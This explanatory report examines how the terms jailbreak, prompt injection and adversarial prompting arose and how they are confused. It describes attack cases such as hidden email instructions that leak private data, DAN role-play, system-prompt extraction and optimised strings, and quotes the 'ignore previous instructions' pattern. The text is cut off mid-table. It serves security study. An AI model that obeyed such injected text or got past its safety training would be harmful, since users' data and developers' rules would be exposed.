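# The names of attacks on language models and their effect on research, benchmarks and regulation

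## How the attacks work and what the terms refer to

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Companies train these models to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, but people have found many inputs that make them fail at one or the other. The names for these inputs overlap. A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. *Prompt injection* is untrusted text that a model follows in place of the developer's or user's instructions. An injection is *direct* when the person using the application types it, and *indirect* when it is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Adversarial prompting* is a loose name for any input meant to make a model misbehave.

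Researchers disagree about the boundaries between the terms. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that jailbreaking can be a kind of prompt injection. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) comes closer to the reverse, since it counts overriding instructions as one of the ways a jailbreak can work. Benchmarks, reports of security flaws and government texts all use these terms, so the disagreement could have practical effects. Judging whether it does requires some idea of what happens inside an application when an attack works.

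### How an application builds a model's input

Most people use a model through an application, such as a shop's chatbot or an email assistant. The application's developer writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes first in the model's input, followed by the user's message. Some applications also fetch documents and add them to the input. If the model is an *agent*, meaning it can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code, the input also includes whatever the tools return. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the documents, tool outputs and other data. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and treat d only as content.

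Before the three parts reach the model, a small piece of software called the chat template joins them into what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a single flat sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes. Special tokens mark where one message ends and another begins. In the format OpenAI (2025) has published for its gpt-oss models, each message consists of an opening marker, a label giving its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), another marker, the content and a closing marker, and nothing else separates it from the others. When a user asks about the weather, the developer's instructions, the question, the model's call to a weather service and the service's reply all end up in one string.

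The labels also determine which message takes priority in a conflict. System outranks developer, developer outranks user, and tool output comes last. (What most people call the system prompt goes under "developer" in this format.) The model follows this ranking only as far as it has been trained to. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training on conversations in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message tries to get the model to break it. The model is rewarded for keeping to the rule. On one test of conflicts between developer and user, this training raised the score of a version of GPT-5 Mini from 0.76 to 0.91, though the model still failed in some cases.

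Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never runs the data as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A recruiter's application might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the hidden line as text from which to predict the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix the flaw completely and should limit what a deceived model can do.

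A model might still learn to keep instructions and data apart internally, and some evidence suggests that models partly do. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measures the distance between the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, for instruction text and for user text. The distance was about 0.61 at the first layer, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8 and then shrank towards the final layers, which determine what the model writes. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role it assigns to a piece of text, and applied them to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct role label. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as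 user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so their style affected the result more than their label did. The gardening test covers a single conversation with a single model, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they put text written like a user's under a tool label.

### Safety training

A system prompt applies to only one application, and the developer's rules in it can be as modest as "only translate". In *safety training*, the model's maker trains it to refuse requests for things the maker wants no user to get. These refusals apply in every application that uses the model, even one without a system prompt.

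They too work only most of the time. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies therefore add other safeguards. Anthropic protects its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring. This has broadened the meaning of "jailbreak", which Anthropic uses for prompting that gets past any of these safeguards, whether or not safety training failed.

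Resistance to jailbreaks does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection, or the reverse, because an injected request can be harmless in itself. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes this point. For example, a company's agent might be allowed to explain a pricing algorithm to an internal auditor but not to customers. A customer who obtains the explanation has broken the developer's rule without asking for anything that safety training covers. Test results support this only loosely. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI found that Claude models respected the ranking of instructions and protected their system prompts well, but were weaker against jailbreaks. However, eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies' jailbreak results were similar once OpenAI allowed for error margins.

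### Six cases and four questions

Six cases cover most of the ground over which the terms compete.

1. A user talks a chatbot that has no system prompt into producing forbidden content, for instance through role-play.
2. A user gets a translation application to do another task, such as writing code.
3. A user gets an application to reveal its system prompt.
4. A stranger sends an email containing instructions. The recipient's AI assistant reads it and sends the recipient's private data to the stranger.
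5. A web page contains text that makes a model, on reading it, produce content that its safety training should make it refuse.
6. A user adds to a forbidden request a string of characters that a computer program has optimised for the purpose, and the model complies.

For each case one can ask who attacks, through which channel the text arrives, whose rule the model breaks and what comes of it.

| Case | Who attacks | Channel | Whose rule | Result |
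|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden content by persuasion | The user | User's message | The model maker's | Forbidden text |
| 2. Translation tool does another task | The user | User's message | The developer's | Text outside the tool's purpose |
| 3. System prompt revealed | The user | User's message | The developer's, if there is one | Disclosure of instructions |
| 4. Email extracts data | An outsider | Email | The user's | An action: private data leaves |
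| 5. Web page elicits forbidden content | An outsider | Web page | The model maker's and the user's | Forbidden text |
| 6. Optimised string | The user | User's message | The model maker's | Forbidden text |

The answer in one column does not determine the answers in the others. Cases 1 and 2 have the same attacker and channel, but case 1 breaks a rule set by the model's maker and case 2 breaks one set by the developer. Cases 1 and 5 produce the same forbidden text, but in case 5 the user has done nothing wrong and may be the one harmed. The result can also differ when everything else is the same. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that only produces text in a chatbot without tools can make an agent read, write, send or run something.

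Attacker and channel go together in all six cases, which may be why people so often let one stand for the other. But a user can also upload a file with instructions planted in it, and a stranger can persuade someone to paste a harmful passage into a chat window. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines direct injection by the attacker, who is the authenticated user, whereas Damianakis and Psounis define it by where the text ends up. The uploaded file is therefore a direct injection under the first definition and an indirect one under the second.

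Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen kinds of attack. There are far fewer terms, and they describe different aspects of an attack. "Jailbreak" indicates whose rule the model broke. "Direct" and "indirect" indicate the channel, or sometimes the attacker. "Prompt injection" describes a mechanism, in which untrusted text displaces an instruction the model should have followed. Case 5 can therefore be both an indirect injection and a jailbreak. For Damianakis and Psounis, Case 1 is only a jailbreak, because without a system prompt the attacker has no instruction to override. They conclude that jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but that neither category contains the other.

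Case 6 gives the same four answers as case 1 but differs in how the attacker found the text. Damianakis and Psounis call this the search method and keep it separate from delivery and goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is about automated injection, but it lists GCG, a well-known program for finding such strings, as a jailbreaking method. An optimised string can be used for either jailbreaking or injection, so the name does not depend on whether a machine produced it.

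Case 3 is hard to classify for a different reason. Damianakis and Psounis class the extraction of a confidential system prompt as an injection. Anthropic mentions it among other types of "jailbreaks", in quotation marks, and does not intend to prevent it, because it publishes its system prompts anyway. Extracting them may therefore break no rule, but if a developer has put passwords into a system prompt, the same disclosure is a serious leak.

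Even if these cases share a cause, anyone deciding which of them to test or forbid still has to distinguish between them. According to OpenAI, a model that gives out disallowed content, one that reveals private information and one that obeys a malicious web page all fail for the same underlying reason, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. If so, the names describe varieties of one fault, and a single remedy might work for all of them. OpenAI's experiment gives this some support, because training on simple conflicts between instructions made the model better both at resisting injections in tool outputs and at refusing disallowed requests. But OpenAI measured those refusals with a written safety policy in the system prompt. Case 1 has no system prompt, so the rule exists only in the model's training, and the experiment does not show whether the same practice would help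 there.

### A test for distortion

People can use a word loosely for years without harm, so loose usage alone proves little. To show that the confusion of terms has distorted something, we would need to find that rival definitions are in use, that the choice between them changes a document or a score, and that this change has a consequence which nothing else explains better.

The definition of an attack can change a benchmark score. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the benchmark defines that goal. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts of the kind in case 1, of which 10 succeed, and 100 of the kind in case 4, of which 40 succeed. The rate is 40% if "prompt injection" covers only case 4 but 25% if it covers both, so the broader definition makes the same product look safer. This meets the condition about scores. It becomes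 distortion if, for instance, a buyer with a limit of 30% accepts the product for an email assistant, where only attacks like case 4 matter.

In practice, the definition of "injection" is rarely the only thing that determines what a dataset contains. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions. They left out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks because those contain no system prompt or developer's rule to override, though a wider definition of injection would have included them. They also used only datasets under one permissive licence so that they could republish the result, and any dataset excluded for its licence is missing for a reason unrelated to the definition.

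Ease of measurement is another explanation to exclude. Researchers may test some of the six cases more than others because those are easier to grade. A script can check whether a model answered only yes or no, but deciding whether an answer gives real help to a poisoner takes judgement. OpenAI chose training tasks that a simple script can grade, partly because AI judges make mistakes. Research funding could also make coverage uneven. A funder who fears biological weapons will pay for work on cases 1 and 6, one who worries about office software will pay for work on case 4, and the published research will reflect those choices under any definition.

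The effect of commercial interest is harder to separate from the effect of the terms themselves. David C warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Sellers have an incentive to choose the definition under which their product does well, and a vague term gives them more room to choose. If a seller could have made much the same claim under an agreed definition, the confusion of terms helped only a little, if at all.

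A serious consequence does not by itself show that an attack's name had an effect, either. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models over a reported jailbreak, and the company suspended both for all users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was potentially narrow. Both sides used the word "jailbreak" and reportedly disagreed about how much the technique could unlock.

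## Where the terms came from and how they came to be confused

These terms are all borrowed, "adversarial" from research on fooling image classifiers, "injection" from database security and "jailbreak" from mobile phones. In its original field, each word came with a fairly clear idea of who attacks and what the attacker gets past, but those ideas differed. From the end of 2022, people were applying all the terms to the same chatbots, and often to the same message.

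### Adversarial inputs

"Adversarial" is the oldest and least specific of the terms. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes adversarial attacks as inputs designed to fool a machine-learning model into erroneous or otherwise unexpected behaviour. To fool an image classifier, an attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Text is harder to tamper with because it consists of separate words and characters, which can't be changed by invisible amounts. Attackers have to misspell, swap or add words.

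In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues searched for "universal adversarial triggers", sequences of tokens that push a model towards a particular prediction when added to any input from a dataset. Case 6, the optimised string, applies the same idea to a model with safety training. Most language models in 2019 did not follow instructions or refuse requests, so the definition of a trigger does not mention either. It covers any added text that reliably makes a model fail.

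That breadth made "adversarial" a convenient label for mixed collections. *Bergeron* (2023), a paper on defending models, used 96 "adversarial prompts" built from 15 templates. Its researchers wrote eleven of the templates and took three from jailbreakchat.com, a site where users shared jailbreaks. The last template used optimised strings from earlier research. All 96 prompts asked about unsafe topics, so they were jailbreaks under this report's definition, but the label "adversarial" would have fitted any other attack too.

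The first paper on what people now call prompt injection used an older term, "adversarial examples". Staff at Preamble, an AI safety company, published it in 2022 as *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) summarises the experiment, in which the researchers gave a model a classification task and added a line telling it to ignore the instructions and choose a different answer. They tried 40 examples on each of four models, GPT-3, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and found all four susceptible. Only GPT-3 was normally directed with written instructions. The other three fill in missing words, so the added line may have distracted them rather than acted as a command.

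### "Prompt injection" and the comparison with SQL

By September 2022, developers were building products on GPT-3 through a paid service. They wrote an instruction, added the user's text and sent both to the model. Riley Goodside, who posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, asked it to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a boast, and the model printed the boast. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must still translate it.

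Simon Willison (2022) named this "prompt injection" on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after reading Goodside's examples. Willison, a software developer who helped create the web framework Django, took the name from SQL injection. In both attacks, a program inserts a user's input into a fixed piece of text and passes on the result with no record of where the input begins. The comparison is about how the text is put together, so the injected part need not ask for anything dangerous. In Willison's later talks, the standard example is a translation application that starts talking like a pirate.

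The name also suggested a fix. Willison hoped for an equivalent of parameterised queries, a version of GPT-3 that would accept an instruction in one slot and blocks of data in others. Niel Thiart, a reader, pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate slots for "instruction" and "input". Attacks placed in the input still worked on that model, so separating the two in the interface was not enough if the model still treated both alike.

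Within the week, Willison quoted a more basic objection in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). A programmer known as glyph argued that defences against SQL injection work by correcting syntax errors. Instructions in English have no formal syntax, so there is no error to correct. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his original post saying that the hoped-for cure was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later criticised the comparison with SQL injection on similar grounds.

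One part of the problem can be fixed much as SQL injection can. Special tokens mark where a message begins or ends. If a user types the characters that spell one of these tokens, poorly written software will convert them into the actual token, and the rest of the user's message will appear to come from someone else. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this equivalent to SQL injection in August 2024, according to Willison's posts tagged "prompt-injection". Software can prevent it by encoding the typed characters as ordinary text, and a widely used library from the company Hugging Face has had a setting for this since August 2023. The fix works because the markers are a formal syntax, so it doesn't stop a plain English sentence that asks the model to change its task.

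The name spread quickly. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained it, together with the SQL comparison, four days after Willison's post. By then the public could try the attack on a Twitter bot, released by a recruitment company on 15 September, that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. People made the bot print nonsense (case 2) and reveal its instructions (case 3). One person told it to threaten the president, and it replied that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work.

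That last reply broke the developer's rule that the bot should write cheerfully about remote work. It was also the sort of statement that safety training is meant to prevent. So within three days of the term being coined, a famous example of prompt injection, which Willison named as a favourite, also looked like what people would soon call a jailbreak.

### Who found the flaw

Willison has said repeatedly that he named the flaw but did not discover it. Goodside publicised it first, but Preamble says it knew months earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the company wrote to OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May 2022, received a confirmation within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. The company kept this private until 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. Jon Cefalu, its chief executive,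 says he discovered the flaw himself.

Later accounts say Preamble originally called the flaw "command injection". Preamble's own captions call it an "injection vulnerability", but they were written after Willison's name had caught on. If the May emails did use the word "injection", two parties made the same comparison independently, which would suggest that it was a natural one for people who knew about security. Either way, Preamble didn't publicize the flaw, so someone else named it. Reporting a flaw privately gives the company time to fix it, but lets whoever first describes the flaw publicly choose the terms in which the public learns about it.

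Cefalu gives a hypothetical example in which a user steals a service but the model produces nothing its maker would object to. Coca-Cola offers a promotional web page that generates pictures, with a hidden instruction to put polar bears in them. Someone who gets past the instruction can use the page to generate any picture, and Coca-Cola pays for the computing.

### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

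*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) introduced the first systematic vocabulary for attacks on language models. It divided them by the attacker's goal. *Goal hijacking* (case 2) turns the model from its task to one the attacker chooses, and *prompt leaking* (case 3) gets it to reveal its instructions.

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how Perez and Ribeiro tested GPT-3 with PromptInject, their program for assembling attacks from interchangeable parts. They took 35 applications of the kind OpenAI suggested building on its models, each with its own instruction and a space for the user's text. In the hijacking tests, they filled the space with text meant to make the model print a target phrase. In the leaking tests, they asked the model to print part or all of its instruction, for instance under the pretext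 of checking the spelling. Success was easy to grade because a script could search the output for the phrase or the instruction.

Simple handwritten attacks worked. Perez and Ribeiro also found that attacks succeeded more often against more capable models, plausibly because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. GPT-3 can give different answers to the same input, so an attacker who fails can try again. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) quantifies this advantage. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs about 1/*p* attempts, so an attack that works 5% of the time should take around 20.

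These results are dated, because GPT-3 was not trained to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI released its first model with such training, GPT-4o mini, in July 2024, and the next day someone got it to write a haiku instead of translating into French. Researchers still use the terms "goal hijacking" and "prompt leaking", and they now study leaking as a separate subject. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* reports a later test in which five handwritten prompts extracted the system prompt more than 60% of the time from every model tried.

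Perez and Ribeiro's abstract also reports that simple inputs can leave GPT-3 "misaligned", a word that later caused confusion. Their experiments measured whether the model had departed from an application's task, but many AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model acts in accordance with human values. A reader who assumes that meaning could mistake goal hijacking for an attack on the model's values.

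### "Jailbreak"

People were jailbreaking iPhones long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. They removed Apple's restrictions from their own phones, usually to install software of their choice, and put nobody else's data at risk. This is close to case 1 and very different from SQL injection, in which somebody attacks a system that belongs to another person.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon began looking for ways around its refusals and sharing the ones that worked. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which asked ChatGPT to play a version of itself without rules. Researchers then adopted both the word "jailbreak" and the users' prompts. *Bergeron*, for example, uses three borrowed templates.

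In July 2023, *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, tied the word "jailbreak" to safety training. The paper proposes two reasons why that training fails, neither of which involves a developer or an application. One is that a model's aims can conflict, because it has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The other is that safety training may not cover everything the model can do. For example, a model that can read an unusual encoding may never have been trained to refuse requests written in it. Attacks designed around these two weaknesses succeeded on every request in a set of unsafe requests, against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

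Users had been less careful to keep the two ideas apart, and with some reason. In March 2023, under the heading "Jailbreaking as prompt injection" in *LLM Prompt Injection*, Dan Corin (2023) recalled that the first successful attempts to get round ChatGPT's content rules began by telling it to ignore all previous instructions, as Goodside's had. Corin supposed that OpenAI responded partly by changing the instructions it placed in front of each conversation. If so, the rule against rude or dangerous answers was partly in the system prompt, and anyone who got past it had overridden a developer's instruction, which is prompt injection under Willison's definition too.

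The similarity also shows in Willison's own series on prompt injection, which includes a December 2022 post called *A new AI game: Give me ideas for crimes to do*. Judging by its title, the post is closer to case 1 than to a hijacked translation tool.

### "Indirect", and then "direct"

Almost all of these early attacks came from the user. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described attacks by a third party. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and other material for the model to read, and to let the model call outside services. An attacker could therefore put instructions in that material and wait for someone else's model to read them. Greshake and colleagues called this *indirect prompt injection* and demonstrated it on applications they had built themselves and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

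The person using the application was now the victim, and the attacker could be anywhere. The phone comparison did not fit this situation, since owners do not jailbreak their own phones by accident. The SQL comparison fit better because it separates trusted from untrusted text without specifying who wrote either. Willison's favourite example changed accordingly. By 2023, in posts collected in the series *Prompt injection* (2025), it was a version of case 4 with an imaginary email assistant called Marvin, and Willison described the danger as far more serious than a translation tool that talks like a pirate.

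Once there was an indirect kind of injection, the original kind needed an adjective too, and "direct injection" came to mean the injections that a user types. This made it easy to include too much in the category. In Goodside's examples, the user's text displaced a developer's instruction, but a definition that mentions only how the text arrives can omit that instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* defines direct injection as an attack in which a malicious user provides the malicious string as part of the prompt. Case 1 fits that definition, although it has no developer's instruction for the user to displace. In its 2023 list of risks, the security organisation OWASP went further and gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection.

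Others have narrowed the term, sometimes in different directions. In October 2024 Anthropic described prompt injection as an attack in which "a malicious user" feeds a model instructions that try to change its intended behaviour. A year later Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described it as attackers hiding instructions in websites, emails and other sources. Read literally, Anthropic's description leaves out case 4 and Stuckey's leaves out case 2. Each was writing about a particular product, Anthropic about how well new models kept to their system prompts and Stuckey about a new browser that acts for its user. But in the same document Anthropic also advised developers to guard against prompt injection when Claude operates a computer, for example by restricting which websites it can reach. The danger there comes mainly from web pages, which Anthropic's definition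 leaves out.

### The dispute of early 2024

The disagreement became public over an attack that was hard to classify. In early 2024 Goodside posted a prompt injection written in invisible text, which a model can read but a person can't see. Someone could copy such text from a web page or document and paste it into a chat without knowing it was there. The instructions would then arrive in the user's own message, as in a jailbreak, but would come from someone else, as in an indirect injection.

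Sander Schulhoff's *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) records the exchange that followed on X, formerly Twitter. Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous author of well-known jailbreaks and one of the most experienced people in the field, questioned whether the attack counted as prompt injection. Goodside explained the difference between injection and jailbreaking. Pliny answered that they had been relying on a definition from Lakera, a company that sells protection against such attacks. They had learned the term from the company's website and not from the post that introduced it some sixteen months earlier. Willison then disagreed with Lakera's definition.

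Schulhoff followed the exchange with some embarrassment. He had organised HackAPrompt, a competition in which thousands of people tried to manipulate language models. OpenAI, Preamble and Hugging Face were among its sponsors, and the resulting paper won an award at a leading conference on language technology. Schulhoff had taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking a model, usually one in a chatbot, into breaking the company's terms of service. Under these definitions, jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection. Willison told him in a follow-up conversation the HackAPrompt paper was wrong, and Schulhoff published a correction on 4 February.

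Schulhoff made the mistake after reading Willison's blog, speaking to Goodside and to Preamble, and going through hundreds of papers and posts. Some of the academic papers conflated the terms, and others gave conflicting definitions. He wrote that he could not find a clear definition, "so I made one up!" He based it on what looked to him like the consensus.

To explain his new view, Schulhoff imagined a website that recommends books. The developer's instruction asks the model for a book to suit a person, and the user is supposed to describe their personality but instead tells the model to threaten the president. In his view this is prompt injection, because the user's text overrides the developer's. If the same user asks ChatGPT for the same threat, it is jailbreaking, because there is no developer's instruction to override. This distinction depends on Schulhoff's assumption that ChatGPT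 has no system prompt. In practice it has one, and a user who gets past a rule written there has done both prompt injection and jailbreaking.

His corrected definition of jailbreaking, "getting a GenAI model to do or say unintended things through prompting", is too broad because it doesn't mention safety training. Cases 2, 3 and 4 all involve a model doing something unintended because of a prompt, so on a strict reading they are jailbreaks too. The same wording appears in the circulating version of *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), the competition's paper, which suggests that Schulhoff later revised the paper. It avoids some of the difficulty by using "prompt hacking" for both kinds of attack.

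Ten months later, a rewritten version of the post introduced another variation. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), which was written to clear up the confusion, defines jailbreaking in two ways. One passage defines it as bypassing a model's safety mechanisms, and another as getting unintended outputs from a model "without any developer instructions". If a user talks a banking chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, that is a jailbreak by the first definition but not by the second, because the chatbot has developer instructions.

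Willison (2024) published *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* on 5 March, a month after Schulhoff's correction. It defines prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as attempts to subvert safety filters built into the models. Willison insists that an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

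Willison's post gives a practical reason for caring about the difference. He thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. In the worst case the model helps with a crime, though he knew of no real example and thought a determined criminal would have other sources. A successful injection can give a stranger the user's private data. He complained that people who want models without safety filters sometimes dismiss prompt injection because they see the defences as another form of censorship. He was claiming that the confusion has consequences, but his evidence was what he had seen people write, with no count of how many thought so or what they built as a result. His ranking of the harms is also dated, because the makers of the 2026 models test them for help with cyberattacks and treat a successful jailbreak as much more than an embarrassment.

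The post acknowledges that the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection is blurred. ChatGPT's image generator took many of its restrictions from a system prompt, so a user could jailbreak it through prompt injection. Jailbreaking techniques can also help with prompt injection, since optimised strings like those in case 6 can defeat filters meant to catch injections. A later attack called Imprompter combined elements of both. Its designers used an optimising program to turn a readable instruction into apparent gibberish that makes a chatbot send the user's personal details to the attacker. They imagined users finding the string on a website that offers useful prompts and pasting it in themselves, so that the user would both enter the attack and be its victim.

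Willison was distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking in 2023, although *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, on the blog of the testing-tool company Promptfoo, says he first did so in 2024. In May 2023 he told an online seminar that prompt injection attacks applications, not the models underneath. By December he was drawing the whole contrast, in an interview with the analyst Kate Holterhoff (Holterhoff and Willison, in *A RedMonk Conversation*). He described jailbreaks as tricks for getting past a model's trained refusals, and complained that people confused them with injection. His example was a 27-page document Meta had published a few days before, which mentioned prompt injection once and defined it as an attempt to circumvent content restrictions. His post of March 2024 later made the distinction easy to cite.

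### How the meaning drifted

Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, had described the general pattern in 2006 and called it *semantic diffusion*. A person or group coins a word, "often with a pretty good definition", and its meaning weakens as it spreads to people who never read the definition. Willison came across the idea in March 2025 while defending another new term, "vibe coding". In his posts tagged "semantic-diffusion", he wrote that he had watched the same thing happen to "prompt injection".

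In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison argues that the terms were confused because people guess a new term's meaning when it seems obvious instead of looking up the definition. He had expected "prompt injection" to be self-explanatory, and it was to anyone who knew SQL injection. Other people assumed it meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which describes a jailbreak at least as well.

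Guessing probably accounts for much of the casual misuse, though this is Willison's impression and he has not tested it. It does not account for Schulhoff, who had read the original post and talked to the people involved. He was misled by the literature, where citations can spread the confusion. *The Alignment Problem in Context* introduces "prompt injection attacks" with references to Perez and Ribeiro, who studied hijacked applications, and to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who studied jailbreaks. It then describes a common strategy, inventing an imaginary scenario in which the model can disregard its safety training, and concludes that prompt injection threatens the attempt to give models human values. A reader who followed up only the jailbreak reference would find this usage natural. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) keeps the usage, but it repeats so much of the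 earlier paper's wording that the two amount to one piece of evidence.

Specialist surveys depart from the original meanings in other ways. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) says that prompt injection is "also referred to as goal hijacking", which turns one of Perez and Ribeiro's two types into a name for the whole and leaves no place for prompt leaking. It separates injection from jailbreaking, but says that disguised wording helps an injection because safety training does not cover everything a model learns in its main training. *Jailbroken* gives that explanation for jailbreaks. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps both of Perez and Ribeiro's types, but its main distinction is between two kinds of disguise. A jailbreak makes a malicious request look harmless, and an injection makes a user's text look like a system instruction. Willison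 draws the distinction differently.

Semantic diffusion also assumes a precise original definition, but Willison's was less precise than his later posts suggest. His September 2022 post explains the mechanism well but does not say what the term excludes, since ChatGPT did not yet exist and few people were talking about jailbreaking language models. He added the rule excluding attacks that have no trusted text to override later, in response to usage he disliked. Even that rule is hard to apply to a commercial chatbot, where a system prompt precedes almost every message. Some of the apparent loss of meaning therefore comes from people deciding differently what the term excludes, which the original post left open.

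*Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a programmer's note, recalls Fowler's optimism that a term blurred by diffusion can recover, as "object-oriented" and "patterns" had. Willison was less optimistic about "prompt injection". He wrote in March 2024 that coining a term is like releasing free software, because somebody has to maintain it afterwards, and he suspected that it was too late for this one.

Willison tried to make the meaning of his next term, "lethal trifecta", impossible to guess. It refers to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, and a listener has to ask what the three things are. The term precisely describes the conditions for case 4, but Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that it covers only data theft. People still need the older, more confusing name for an injected instruction that makes an agent delete files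 or spend money.

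## Rival definitions applied to the same attacks

Most current definitions of "prompt injection" follow one of four usages, labeled here *override*, *outsider*, *umbrella* and *synonym*. The usages differ mainly on whether the application's user can be the attacker and whether defeating safety training is enough to make an attack an injection.

### Four usages

In the override usage, an injection displaces instructions that the model should have followed, and a jailbreak defeats safety training. Willison separates the terms this way, as do Damianakis and Psounis. An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, instead defines the terms by the attacker's objective. An injection is meant to take over the application's task, and a jailbreak is meant to obtain content that breaks the rules. An attacker can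 want both, and the survey accepts that the two often compound.

In the outsider usage, only someone other than the user can carry out a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes instructions placed in external content. This makes sense for a company warning customers that a stranger could turn their agent against them, since customers don't need to be warned about their own attacks. Anthropic has moved the same way. In October 2024 it wrote of "a malicious user", but its May 2025 document on Claude 4, quoted in Willison's posts tagged "jailbreaking" (2026), describes elements in the agent's environment, such as pop-ups and hidden text.

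In another version of its explanation, OpenAI wrote that the idea of a third party misleading the model "led to the term" prompt injection. This history is less convincing, because Willison coined the term five months before Greshake and colleagues described third-party attacks.

Under the umbrella usage, jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Schulhoff held this view until early 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put jailbreaking under direct injection in its taxonomy. Willison read the taxonomy in January 2024 and criticised this as a misclassification. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* finds the same arrangement in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and in OWASP's 2025 risk list. OWASP had earlier treated "jailbreaking" and "direct injection" as synonyms. Pillar Security sees some logic in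 the grouping, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. But all six cases involve crafted input, so by that reasoning they would all count as prompt injection.

Microsoft commonly uses "jailbreak" as a synonym for "direct prompt injection", so an attack's name depends on the channel through which it arrives. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* refers to "jailbreaks, also known as direct prompt injection attacks". Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, contrasts a direct attack "known as a jailbreak" with an indirect one hidden in, for example, an email. When Microsoft released its detection product Prompt Shields, it sorted attacks into "direct (jailbreak) and indirect".

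The table applies each usage to the six cases. OpenAI's definitions cover only injection, so the outsider column assumes that "jailbreak" still means an attack on safety training. Case 3 assumes that the developer wanted to keep the system prompt secret.

| Case | Override | Outsider | Umbrella | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden content by persuasion | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Injection and jailbreak | Direct injection, alias jailbreak |
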